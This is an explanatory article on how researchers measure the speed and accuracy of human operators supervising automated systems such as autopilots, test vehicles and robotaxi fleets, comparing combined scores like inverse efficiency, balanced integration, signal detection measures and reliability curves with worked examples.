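# Measuring how fast and how well human operators decide when they supervise automated systems

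## What an operator of an automated system decides, and how the time is counted

In supervisory control, a person oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself. Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop report for the US National Research Council, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting such a process. The person, called the operator, can correct, stop or replace what the machine does. Airline pilots and power station staff have worked this way for decades, and some people in and around self-driving vehicles now do too.

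Researchers who study operators mostly record accuracy, which is the share of decisions that were right, and decision latency, which is the time from a stated starting event to the decision. Measuring latency requires a defined start and end, and researchers choose different ones. Accuracy is awkward to measure because the right decision is usually to leave the machine alone, which produces nothing to record.

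Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation can leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and sorted them into two kinds. The first is monitoring the system, and the second is calling someone more experienced or taking over if it goes wrong. Finding the fault requires reasoning and taking over requires manual skill, so a single "response time" usually includes time spent on both.

### Three supervisory jobs

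An airline pilot with the autopilot on keeps deciding whether the aircraft is on the right path. Under *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to airlines, the pilots are responsible for the path even when the automatic systems are on. One pilot controls the path and the other monitors, ready to step in. *Flight Path Monitoring* (2025), an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, defines monitoring as comparing live data with the values the crew expects and intervening in time when needed. The crew can leave the autopilot alone, give it a new target or mode, or disconnect it and fly by hand. If they do nothing, the autopilot keeps flying and any fault continues.

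FAA (2022) recounts a case of this kind. The crew of an airliner cruising at about 31,000 feet noticed failure lights for the inertial navigation system, cross-checked their instruments and found that the aircraft was banked steeply to the right. The aircraft lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached supersonic speed before they recovered it, but nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that an autopilot failure could roll an aircraft slowly into such a bank.

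A safety driver in an automated test vehicle watches both the road and the car's behaviour, and judges whether what the car is about to do is safe. The driver can let it continue, brake, steer, or switch the automation off. If the driver does nothing, the car carries out whatever its software has planned, including any error the software has not detected. In traffic, a few seconds may pass between the error and its consequence.

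A remote operator works away from the vehicle, over a network, and at most companies waits for the vehicle to send a request. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote operators on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars, according to *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026). This ratio works only because nobody watches the cars continuously. According to Waymo (2024), the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an answer, and resolves the vast majority of such situations without one.

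Other companies set different limits on the operator's job. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and its remote staff can only give information or advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the US senator Edward Markey that an unanswered request should not affect a truck's safety, because the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, its operators can drive a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour, but only after other options have failed. Waymo's operators do anything from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the car's software can reject the suggestion.

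If a pilot or safety driver does nothing, the automation continues, whereas a vehicle whose remote operator doesn't respond usually waits, resolves the problem itself or pulls over. Waymo's letter to Markey gives correctness and handling time as the two measures of an agent's performance. If the software resolves most requests before an agent answers, the requests that agents do answer are probably harder on average, and the average handling time covers only those.

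### One response, several durations

A response to a fault passes through a series of points, from when the fault begins to when the system is stable again. The times below are invented and describe a safety driver in a test car whose software has started to follow an old lane marking.

| Point | What happens | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Event begins | The car starts to drift left | 0.0 s |
| Alert | A chime requests that the driver take over | 3.0 s |
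| Noticing | The driver looks up and sees the drift | 4.5 s |
| Diagnosis | The driver works out that the car is following the wrong line | 6.0 s |
| Choice | The driver settles on steering instead of braking | 6.5 s |
| First action | The driver begins to turn the wheel | 7.0 s |
| Completed action | The drift stops | 8.5 s |
| Recovery | The car runs steadily in the middle of its lane | 12.0 s |

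A researcher measuring how quickly the driver acted after understanding the problem would report 1 second, from 6.0 to 7.0. One measuring takeover time, a common measure in driving studies that runs from the system's request to the first deliberate steering or pedal input, would report 4 seconds. One measuring how long the car was off its proper course would report 12 seconds. All three would be right, but a reader who saw only the numbers could easily think they described different drivers.

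Some of these points are much easier to observe than others. The car's computer can time the chime and the steering input to within milliseconds. A camera can record where the driver looks, but drivers can look at something without noticing it. Diagnosis and choice leave no direct trace, so researchers must infer them.

Psychologists met this problem in the laboratory long before self-driving cars existed. Arthur Jensen, who studied reaction time and intelligence, had people hold down a "home" button until a light came on, then release it and press the button beside the light. The time to release was meant to measure the decision, and the time from release to press was meant to measure the movement. But people can release the button before they have decided and finish choosing while the hand is moving. Similarly, a driver can grab the wheel before working out where to steer, and the log would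 then record a much shorter decision time than the driver actually took.

The start of the interval is at least as hard to determine. US certification rules from the FAA require a visual and an auditory warning to each pilot after the autopilot disengages, which provides a clear starting point. Many faults have no such starting point. In its guidance on approving autopilots, the FAA distinguishes a "hardover", in which a control moves to its full displacement in a brief time, from a "slowover", in which it moves away from the correct value over a relatively long period. One of the main concerns with a slowover is that the pilot will recognize it late. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If one engine loses thrust, the system may correct with roll, and the pilot may not notice the problem immediately.

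If an analyst counts from the start of a slow fault, the crew's latency includes time when there was little or nothing to see. Counting from the moment the crew noticed the fault removes that time, but it also removes any failure to look at the instruments, which may be what went wrong. The FAA's guidance takes a sensible approach for design purposes: a manufacturer that relies on the crew to limit a failure should identify both the information that would prompt them (motion, alerts, displays) and the response it assumes.

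Senator Edward J. Markey asked vehicle companies for the time from a vehicle's request until a human begins to interact with it, and from the human's input until the vehicle acts. The companies largely gave network latency instead, which is the delay in sending data. Waymo reported median one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, and stated separately that the whole interval from request to delivered advice averages "a matter of seconds". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, then compared the companies on their network figures, which ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. None of those figures includes the time a person spends looking and deciding. If an answer takes five seconds, using Waymo's overseas staff rather than its US staff adds about 0.2 seconds for the round trip, or 4 percent.

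### Time required and time available

Whether four seconds is quick depends on the time budget, meaning the time available before a decision comes too late to help. Researchers express time pressure as a ratio:

time pressure = time required ÷ time available

The operator can finish in time if the ratio is below 1, but even a correct decision comes too late if it is above 1. In the invented example, suppose the car would cross into the oncoming lane 9.0 seconds after the drift began. The chime sounded at 3.0 seconds, so the driver had 6.0 seconds left. The driver took 5.5 of those seconds to stop the drift, so the ratio was 5.5 ÷ 6.0, or 0.92. If the chime had sounded one second later and the driver had responded at the same pace, the ratio would have been 5.5 ÷ 5.0, or 1.10, and the car would have crossed into the oncoming lane.

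Both times in the ratio must be counted from the same starting point, and the time required must run until the action has taken effect. The driver had only half a second to spare, because the danger continues after the driver starts to turn the wheel. Using the 4-second takeover time as the time required would give a ratio of 0.67 and overstate the margin as a third of the budget.

An average also doesn't show how slow the slowest responses are. Most response times cluster near the fast end, with a long tail of slower ones, because a lapse of attention can add seconds but nobody can respond in much less than a tenth of a second. If the average across many drivers were 5.5 seconds, some would have needed more than 6.

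The time budget is easiest to define where a physical limit sets it, such as the ground or an oncoming car. The FAA's autopilot guidance therefore gives special attention to failures below 500 feet and allows for slower correction by the crew in cruise. The budget is harder to define for remote assistance. Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, both told Markey that their vehicles do not depend on remote staff to avoid collisions in real time. When a car has stopped to wait for an answer, the deadline may depend on how long the drivers behind it will wait, or on whether an ambulance needs the lane, so someone has to decide what counts as too late before the ratio is meaningful.

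### Why faster decisions tend to be worse ones

Given the same information, people who decide faster tend to make more errors. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off and commonly explain it with models of evidence accumulation. In these models, a person collects small, unreliable pieces of evidence and decides once one answer has enough support. A deadline lowers the amount of support the person waits for. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, reviewed earlier research on the subject and described the resulting decisions as faster but potentially less accurate.

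A small calculation makes the mechanism clearer. Imagine a remote operator who has to judge from video whether a bus has its stop lights on. Each glance takes half a second and points to the right answer 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The operator replies as soon as one answer leads the other by *k* glances. The chance of a wrong reply is then

1 ÷ (1 + (0.7 ÷ 0.3)^*k*)

With a required lead of three, the operator is wrong about 7 percent of the time and takes 3.2 seconds on average. With a lead of two, the error rate is 16 percent and the average time is 1.7 seconds. An operator in a great hurry accepts a lead of one, replies after a single glance and is wrong 30 percent of the time. These differences come only from the operator's caution, since eyesight and skill are the same in all three cases.

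Better evidence can make decisions both faster and more accurate. If a sharper picture or more experience makes each glance right 80 percent of the time, an operator who waits for a lead of two decides in 1.5 seconds and is wrong about 6 percent of the time, which is faster and more accurate than the cautious operator above. A short latency may therefore come from skill or from haste, and researchers cannot tell which from latency alone. This is one reason they have devised scores that combine speed with accuracy.

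A road scene changes while the operator looks at it, although the simple model assumes it doesn't. A longer look can therefore leave the operator with a well-supported answer to a question that no longer applies. Neerincx and colleagues note that people in changing situations have to keep judging whether more information is worth the delay. They also note that experts often develop shortcuts that work well under uncertainty, so a deadline that ruins a novice's decisions may do much less damage to an expert's.

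The number of options also affects decision time. Hick's law, named after the British psychologist William Edmund Hick, puts the average time to choose among *n* equally likely options at roughly *b* × log₂(*n* + 1), where *b* is a constant fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, going from three options to seven adds only as much time as going from one to three. Hick worked with lamps and matching keys, and later experiments found exceptions, including some with very familiar signals, so the formula is a poor guide to the exact time a pilot needs to choose an autopilot mode. Designers can still expect a yes-or-no prompt to take less time to answer than a menu of manoeuvres, other things being equal.

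### Four outcomes of supervision

Accuracy needs to be defined as carefully as latency. At any moment the automation is either right or wrong, and the operator either steps in or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator steps in | Operator lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation is wrong** | Fault caught | Fault missed |
| **Automation is right** | Correct action wrongly stopped | Correct action accepted |

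Time also affects how a result is classified in the table, because a fault the operator spots after the time budget has run out is, for practical purposes, a missed fault.

In the two outcomes in the right-hand column, a pilot or safety driver does nothing, so there is no action to time. An average latency therefore covers only the occasions on which someone stepped in. A driver who misses the three hardest faults in a session but reacts quickly to the easy ones will still have a short average latency. Remote operators are easier to time because a reply of "yes, go on" leaves a record, just as a refusal does.

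To place a real event in the table, an analyst must first identify the machine action that the operator was reviewing. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that had stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026. The car sent a prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a remote agent in Michigan replied "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus, without a crash. The agent's error belongs under correct actions wrongly stopped, because the car was right to wait and the agent's answer ended the wait. If the analyst instead treated driving past the bus as the action under review, the error would look like a missed fault, because nobody stopped the car.

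Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine does or recommends without checking it against other evidence. It mainly causes operators to miss faults. Neerincx and colleagues suggest that time pressure can increase the risk that people accept or reject a machine's output uncritically, because they have less opportunity to deliberate.

Situation awareness is usually defined, following the engineer Mica Endsley, as perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. The airline crew in the slow roll lacked the first of these, because they did not know the plane was banking until the failure lights prompted them to check their instruments. A remote operator who has not been watching the vehicle starts each request with very little situation awareness, and has to build it from the video while the handling time is running.

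## Formulas that combine speed and accuracy

"Efficiency" has no agreed definition in research on human performance. Experimental psychologists often divide response time by accuracy. Vision scientists compare a person's performance with the best possible given the evidence, while workload researchers compare it with the effort the person put in. Other analysts use the full distribution of response times instead of averages. Two studies can therefore both report that a decision aid made operators more efficient when they measured quite different things.

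### Scores built from time and proportion correct

Suppose two remote operators, P and Q, answer the same requests. P averages 4 seconds per request and is right 80 percent of the time, while Q averages 6 seconds and is right 96 percent of the time.

The oldest way to turn each record into one number is the inverse efficiency score, which the psychologists James Townsend and Gregory Ashby proposed in 1978:

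inverse efficiency = mean time of correct responses ÷ proportion correct

The result is in seconds, and lower is better. P scores 4 ÷ 0.80 = 5.0 seconds and Q scores 6 ÷ 0.96 = 6.25 seconds, so P does better. The score is easier to understand as a response time increased to account for errors than as the average energy a system consumes, which is how Townsend and Ashby thought of it.

The rate correct score, which Dan Woltz and Christopher Was introduced in 2006, turns the fraction over:

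rate correct = number of correct responses ÷ total time spent on all responses

In 100 requests, operator P gives 80 correct answers in 400 seconds, a rate correct score of 0.20 per second. Operator Q gives 96 in 600 seconds, a score of 0.16, so P is ahead again. The two measures can still differ, because only the rate correct score includes time spent on wrong answers. If P took 4 seconds for each correct answer but 9 for each wrong one, P's total time would rise to 500 seconds and the rate correct score would fall to 0.16, the same as Q's. P's inverse efficiency would stay at 5.0.

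Vandierendonck (2016), in *A comparison of methods to combine speed and accuracy measures of performance*, proposed adding the errors to the response time instead of dividing by accuracy, since most statistical methods in cognitive psychology assume linear relationships. The linear integrated speed-accuracy score is

mean correct time + proportion of errors × (standard deviation of times ÷ standard deviation of errors)

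Both standard deviations come from the individual's own responses, and their ratio converts errors into seconds. Suppose P's and Q's times each have a standard deviation of 2 seconds across requests. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard deviation of the errors is √(*e*(1 − *e*)), where *e* is the error rate. This gives 0.40 for P and about 0.20 for Q. P then scores 4 + 0.20 × (2 ÷ 0.40) = 5.0 seconds, and Q scores about 6.4.

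The balanced integration score, from the psychologists Heinrich Liesefeld and Markus Janczyk, compares each person with a group:

balanced integration = standardised accuracy − standardised time

To standardise a value, the analyst subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the operators in P and Q's group average 5 seconds and 88 percent accuracy, with standard deviations of 2 seconds and 6 percentage points. P is 8 points below average in accuracy (−1.33) and 1 second faster than average (−0.50), so P's score is −1.33 − (−0.50) = −0.83. Q's score is 1.33 − 0.50 = +0.83. Higher scores are better on this measure, so Q ranks ahead of P.

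| Score | P (4 s, 80%) | Q (6 s, 96%) | Ahead | Implied cost of one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse efficiency | 5.0 s | 6.25 s | P | 5 to 6 s |
| Rate correct | 0.20 per s | 0.16 per s | P | 5 to 6 s |
| Linear integrated | 5.0 s | 6.4 s | P | 5 to 10 s |
| Balanced integration | −0.83 | +0.83 | Q | 33 s |

### The price of an error

The formulas disagree because they set different penalties for an error, as the last column of the table shows. Over 100 requests, P takes 200 fewer seconds than Q but makes 16 more errors, so the two are level if one error is as bad as 12.5 seconds of delay. Formulas with a smaller penalty rank P higher, and those with a larger one rank Q higher.

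Under inverse efficiency, an operator who is 96 percent correct ties with P at 4.8 seconds per request, because 4.8 ÷ 0.96 is also 5.0. That operator makes 16 fewer errors than P per hundred requests and takes 0.8 seconds longer on each, so one error counts as much as 5 seconds of extra time. Under the balanced score, one standard deviation of accuracy (6 percentage points) has the same weight as one standard deviation of time (2 seconds), so one error counts as much as 2 ÷ 0.06, or about 33 seconds.

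Neither time penalty reflects the harm that errors do. If a wrong reply makes the car ask again, which adds 5 seconds, P's requests take an average of 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 5.0 seconds and Q's take 6.2, so P is the better operator. If a wrong reply leaves the car blocking a lane for five minutes, the averages are 64 seconds for P and 18 for Q, so Q is better. A wrong reply that sends a car past a stopped school bus could injure a child, and it would be strange to express that harm in seconds.

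Some scoring schemes set an explicit penalty for errors. The bin score of Hughes, Linck and colleagues sorts correct responses into ten groups by speed, gives them 1 to 10 penalty points, and gives every error 20. In a 2016 comparison, Vandierendonck kept the 20 but described the choice as arbitrary. *The usefulness and precision of active manipulation of speed-accuracy trade-offs* outlines an experiment in which participants know the penalty beforehand: they gain points for correct answers, lose points for wrong ones, and try to score as many as they can in a fixed time. With no deduction for errors, points per second are the same as the rate correct score, and P does better. A deduction of just one point per error puts Q slightly ahead, with 0.153 points per second to P's 0.150.

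The penalty for an error can also depend on the time budget. With signed residual time, a correct answer adds the time left before the deadline to the score, and a wrong answer subtracts it. If wrong answers take as long as correct ones, then under a 10-second deadline P averages 6 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 3.6 seconds and Q averages 4 × (0.96 − 0.04) = 3.7. Under an 8-second deadline P is ahead, by 2.4 to 1.8. This dependence on the deadline makes some sense for supervision, since saving time matters more when there is little of it, but the formula also penalizes fast mistakes more than slow ones, and fast mistakes are not always worse.

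### Statistical faults of ratio scores

Inverse efficiency divides average response time by the proportion of correct responses, and dividing one noisy measurement by another makes the result noisier. Bruyer and Brysbaert (2011), in *Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology*, tested this on a French data set in which 25 people had judged each of 38,335 letter strings to be a word or not. People recognise common words faster and more accurately than rare ones, so a good score should correlate strongly with word frequency. Frequency explained 33 percent of the variance in response times but only 12 percent of the variance in inverse efficiency. The average time for a word never exceeded 1.5 seconds, yet some words had inverse efficiency scores above 15 seconds because fewer than one person in ten had recognised them.

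The penalty for errors also grows faster as accuracy falls. The score multiplies response time by 1.1 at 90 percent correct, 1.4 at 70 percent and 1.7 at 60 percent. At low accuracy there are few correct responses to average, and some are lucky guesses. When Bruyer and Brysbaert kept only words with at least 90 percent correct responses, frequency explained the same share of variance (28 percent) in both measures. They advise against using the score when accuracy is below 90 percent, which would already rule it out for P.

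Small samples make inverse efficiency even less reliable. If a safety driver meets ten faults in a session and responds to the ones caught in 4 seconds on average, catching nine gives a score of 4.4 seconds and catching eight gives 5.0. A single fault, which the driver might miss by blinking at the wrong moment, changes the score by more than half a second. Faults are rare in real operation, so a session would usually have fewer than ten.

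Bruyer and Brysbaert also used inverse efficiency to recalculate results from published experiments. In some experiments nothing changed, in others a significant effect disappeared or a new one appeared, and in several some effects disappeared while others appeared. The score did help in one case, where people named the emotion in faces blended with a neutral expression. They were slowest at 30 percent emotion and somewhat faster at 10 percent, which made the faintest expressions look easier. But accuracy dropped sharply at 10 percent, and inverse efficiency correctly showed that those faces were the hardest.

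The opposite problem arises when accuracy barely varies. If everyone in a group is between 95 and 100 percent correct, the division changes response times by about 5 percent at most, so the combined score is in effect a measure of speed. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures*, a study of how well people compare quantities, reports a similar result. The efficiency score correlated highly with mean response time but with none of the accuracy measures.

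Combining speed and errors in one score also assumes that they come from the same mental process. Vandierendonck's 2016 comparison gives a counterexample in which people learning to sort objects by a hidden rule make errors because they don't yet know the rule, so slowing down would not help much. Similarly, a remote operator who doesn't know what a local road sign means needs training, but a score that mixes errors with response time doesn't show why the errors happened.

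### Whether a combined score removes the trade-off

Many researchers use these scores hoping to cancel out the effects of haste and caution and measure only skill. Inverse efficiency does this only when time and accuracy change by the same factor, which rarely happens in real trade-offs. In the earlier example of an operator judging a bus's lights from half-second glances, the inverse efficiency score is about 3.5 seconds with a required lead of three glances, 2.0 with a lead of two and 0.7 with a lead of one. The operator's skill is the same in all three cases, but the score is by far the best with a lead of one, when the operator glances once and gets three answers in ten wrong.

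Townsend and Ashby advised using inverse efficiency only where slower conditions also produce more errors, but Bruyer and Brysbaert found that many later studies did not report checking this. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* reaches a similar conclusion about combined scores in general, which it says can be useful only if the effects on speed and errors point in the same direction. There is then no conflict between speed and accuracy for the combined score to resolve, though it can make a weak effect easier to detect.

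Liesefeld and Janczyk designed the balanced score for cases where speed and accuracy lead to different conclusions. Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*, tested it and other combined scores on simulated data. The linear and balanced scores stayed constant when the simulation offset every change in speed with a matching change in errors. But when more realistic models of how people decide produced the trade-off, every score changed with the simulated person's caution.

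The balanced score's developers objected to Vandierendonck's calculation. Vandierendonck (2021), in *Correction*, acknowledged using the wrong standard deviation and recalculated, but kept the original conclusion. The trade-off still had a significant effect on the balanced score in all 40 versions of the main simulation of deliberate caution. The developers replied that the simulated people had been unrealistically alike. They ran 1,000 simulated experiments with 20 people in each and varied only their caution. Mean response time differed significantly in 85 percent of the experiments, and the balanced score in 6.7 percent, close to the 5 percent expected by chance.

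The two scores disagree largely because the linear score uses the standard deviation of one person's responses, while the balanced score uses the standard deviation of people's averages. If P and Q's linear scores used the group's figures (2 seconds and 6 points), P would score 10.7 seconds and Q 7.3, and the ranking would reverse to match the balanced score. The developers' simulations support their choice for the situations they covered. *A Systematic Investigation of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Within-Subject Designs*, by Narraway, Liesefeld and Janczyk, describes work to extend the tests to a wider range of settings and scores.

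Vandierendonck pointed out in 2021 that the balanced score depends on who else is in the sample. If the other operators had been more uniform in speed, so that the group's standard deviation was 0.5 seconds instead of 2, P would have scored +0.67 and Q −0.67, although neither had done anything differently. Every group's average score is zero, so two groups' averages can't show which group is better. A company also can't use the score as a fixed standard for licensing operators.

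Vandierendonck's alternative is to mix easy and hard cases at random, so that people can't settle into a separate level of caution for each kind. With this design, all the scores detected real differences between the conditions. It works when the same people face both conditions, such as working with and without an alert. It doesn't help an employer compare P with Q, because they differ in how cautious they are on every request.

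### Separating caution from skill with a model

The drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed in the 1970s, is a continuous version of the glance example, with a boundary for each answer in place of the required lead. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* (Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues, 2020) describes its main parameters. The drift rate *v* is how fast useful evidence builds up, which depends on the person's ability and the clarity of the material. The boundary separation *a* is how much evidence the person requires, which reflects caution. Non-decision time is a fixed delay that evidence doesn't affect, such as the time to press a button.

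In the simplest version, with no leaning towards either answer and the noise set to 1, proportion correct *p* and mean decision time *T* determine the other two:

*v* = √( ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × (2*p* − 1) ÷ 2*T* )

*a* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ÷ *v*

If P and Q each spend 1 second on things other than deciding, they have 3 and 5 seconds of decision time. P then has a drift rate of 0.37 and a boundary separation of 3.7, while Q has 0.54 and 5.9. On this model, Q is more cautious and also gathers evidence faster, even though Q responds more slowly. If P waited for as much evidence as Q does, P would take about 7.3 seconds and be right 90 percent of the time, which is both slower and less accurate than Q. Inverse efficiency ranked P ahead of Q because stopping early improved P's score so much.

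Stafford and colleagues simulated experiments that compared two groups, with 40 decisions per person, response times of about a second and accuracy of about 90 percent. By estimating the drift rate, they could detect real differences in ability with far fewer participants than by using response time or accuracy alone. They also showed that the trade-off between speed and accuracy follows a curve, and that near the top of it, much more time adds very little accuracy. A linear score may therefore work over part of the range but be misleading near the ends.

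Vandierendonck warns that estimating the model's parameters well takes more data than most experiments collect, and that it is unclear which of several competing models to choose. A response deadline can also distort the estimates by cutting off the slowest responses, and operators usually work under a deadline. The standard model describes a choice between two answers based on evidence of constant quality. It fits a yes-or-no question about a parked bus reasonably well, but it fits less well when a pilot is working out why the aircraft is banking, because the pilot looks for new evidence and changes the question along the way.

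### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

The scores so far treat all errors alike, although missing a fault and needlessly stopping a correct action do different kinds of harm. Signal detection theory keeps them apart. Take an automation fault as the "signal". The hit rate is then the share of faults that the operator catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions that the operator wrongly stops. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, use the two standard measures of the theory:

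sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

decision criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. Sensitivity measures how well the operator can tell faulty behaviour from correct behaviour. It is 0 for someone who is guessing and close to 5 for someone who is almost never wrong. The criterion measures whether the operator leans towards stepping in (negative values) or letting the machine continue (positive values).

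An operator, R, who catches 90 percent of faults and wrongly stops 10 percent of correct actions has a *d′* of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and a *c* of 0. Another operator, S, who catches 98 percent of faults and wrongly stops 31 percent of correct actions has almost the same *d′*, 2.55, but a *c* of −0.78. The two are about equally good at telling faults from correct actions, but S steps in on weaker evidence. An employer who wanted S to stop fewer correct actions could change the instructions, whereas raising either operator's *d′* would take better training or better displays.

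Plain accuracy does not show this, and it also changes with the base rate of failure, the share of cases in which the automation is wrong. If half of the cases are faults, R is right 90 percent of the time and S 84 percent. If one case in ten is a fault, R is still right 90 percent of the time, but S drops to 72 percent.

The meaning of a negative *c* depends on what a study counts as a signal. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants decided whether to accept an automated system's recommended plan, and a hit meant accepting the plan when it was right. A negative *c* there means a tendency to agree with the automation, the reverse of its meaning for R and S.

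The formulas also fail when an operator catches every fault, because *z* of 100 percent is infinite. The same study used a common correction, replacing a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5) ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of cases. A perfect record on 10 faults becomes 95 percent, with a *z* of 1.64, and a perfect record on 100 faults becomes 99.5 percent, with a *z* of 2.58. This makes *d′* almost one unit higher in the second case, only because there were more faults to catch.

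Neither measure contains any time, so the time budget affects them only if the researcher counts late catches as misses.

### Performance against an ideal

Sensitivity also allows a comparison with the best possible performance. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* gives the usual formula:

efficiency = (observed *d′* ÷ ideal *d′*)²

The ideal observer is a theoretical one who makes the best use of the evidence. Efficiency is based on the square of *d′* because independent pieces of evidence add up in terms of *d′* squared, so four equally good looks at something double *d′*. A person with an efficiency of 25 percent therefore does as well as an ideal observer with a quarter of the evidence. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, a paper on reading medical scans, treats efficiency as the fraction of relevant information that a person uses.

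For an operator with an automated aid, the ideal combines the operator's own judgement with the aid's. If the two make independent errors and the aid reports how strong its evidence is, then

ideal *d′* = √( operator's *d′*² + aid's *d′*² )

Bartlett and McCarley used an aid that was right 93 percent of the time and compared people's results with several ways of combining two opinions. If an operator who is right 80 percent of the time without help (*d′* = 1.68) works with this aid (*d′* = 2.95), and neither is biased towards one answer, the ideal combination of their judgments has a *d′* of 3.40.

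| What the operator does | Resulting *d′* | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 1.68 | 25% |
| Flips a coin when the two disagree | 2.21 | 42% |
| Sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements | 2.82 | 69% |
| Always follows the aid | 2.95 | 75% |
| Weighs both sets of evidence ideally | 3.40 | 100% |

Many real aids report only "fault" or "no fault", which lowers the ceiling. The best strategy is then to require less evidence of a fault after the aid has reported one, and more after it has not. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions* sets out the calculation. If *p* is the probability of a fault given the aid's report, the operator should shift the criterion by

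ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) ÷ *d′*

where *d′* is the operator's unaided sensitivity. In the example, with faults in half of all cases, *p* is 0.93 after a report of a fault and the shift is −1.54, so the operator should step in unless there is quite strong evidence that all is well. After a report of no fault, the shift is +1.54. An operator who does this perfectly reaches a *d′* of 3.09, so the coin-flipper's efficiency rises from 42 to 51 percent without any change in behaviour. An efficiency figure therefore means little unless the study says which ideal it used.

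The formula for the shift assumes that a missed fault and a needless stop are equally bad. If a missed fault is far worse, the operator should step in more readily than the formula indicates.

An operator who always follows the yes-or-no aid is right 93 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the perfect operator, and has an efficiency of 91 percent against this ideal. With an aid this good, an operator can achieve a high efficiency without checking anything. In practice people usually rely on the aid too little, and *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, found that they fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable.

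### Performance against effort

Workload researchers use "cognitive efficiency" for the balance between how well people perform and how hard they have to work. The usual formula comes from Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer, who introduced it in 1993 to compare methods of teaching:

cognitive efficiency = (standardised performance − standardised effort) ÷ √2

People usually rate their own effort on a numerical scale. The formula divides by √2 so that, on a graph with effort on one axis and performance on the other, the score is the distance from a person's point to the diagonal where the two are equal. This division rescales the scores without changing their order.

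An operator whose performance is one standard deviation above average and whose effort is half a standard deviation above average scores (1 − 0.5) ÷ 1.41 = 0.35. An operator whose performance is half a standard deviation below average and whose effort is 1.5 standard deviations below average scores higher, at (−0.5 + 1.5) ÷ 1.41 = 0.71. That result may be reasonable for choosing between two textbooks, but it is odd for someone watching an automated car, because low effort may mean that the person has stopped paying attention.

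The score can still be informative alongside its two parts. If an aid leaves accuracy unchanged but operators report working less hard, they may have capacity to spare for the next problem, a benefit that accuracy alone would not show. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams* reports higher cognitive efficiency when 28 military personnel had automated decision support in simulated combat, though the benefit varied by role and team. Like the balanced integration score, the cognitive efficiency score depends on the group and gives equal weight to one standard deviation of each component. People also differ in what they mean by an effort rating of 7 out of 10.

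### Using the whole distribution of response times

An aid may speed up easy decisions and slow down hard ones while leaving the average where it was. The workload capacity coefficient, written *C*(*t*), can show this because it has a separate value for every moment *t*. Let *S*(*t*) be the share of responses still outstanding at time *t*. The quantity *H*(*t*) = −ln *S*(*t*) then measures how much of the work people have completed by that time. For a single task with and without an aid, one common form is

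*C*(*t*) = *H*(*t*) with the aid ÷ *H*(*t*) without it

A value of 1 means the aid makes no difference to processing speed, a value above 1 means people work faster with it, and a value below 1 means they work slower. Suppose operators answer 60 percent of requests within 4 seconds without an aid and 70 percent with one. *C*(4) is then 1.20 ÷ 0.92, or 1.3. By 8 seconds they have answered 95 percent without the aid and 93 percent with it, so *C*(8) is 0.89. The aid speeds up quick decisions but slows the last few, perhaps because operators stop to work out why they disagree with it.

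*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* applied a version of the coefficient to people sorting shapes with automated cues. Valid cues generally left the coefficient at about 1, meaning they neither raised nor lowered processing efficiency. The basic coefficient works best when errors are few. It uses only response times, so an aid that encouraged people to guess quickly would raise it.

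Safety engineers start from the deadline instead. The human cognitive reliability method, which G. W. Hannaman and colleagues developed for the nuclear industry in 1984, estimates the probability that a crew has still not responded by time *t*. For well-practised actions the curve is

probability of no response = exp( −[ (*t* ÷ *T*½ − 0.7) ÷ 0.407 ]^1.2 )

Here *T*½ is the median response time, by which half of crews would have acted. The analyst begins with a typical median and adjusts it for the crew's experience and stress and for the quality of the controls. The curve's constants differ between tasks in which the crew follows written rules and unfamiliar tasks in which they have to reason from general knowledge.

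In one published example, a reactor fails to shut down automatically and the crew has to shut it down by hand. The typical median response time was 25 seconds, which the analysts raised by 28 percent for stress, to 32 seconds. The crew had about 79 seconds before pressure in the system became excessive. Since 79 ÷ 32 is 2.47, the formula gives a probability of failure of 0.0029, or about 3 failures in 1,000.

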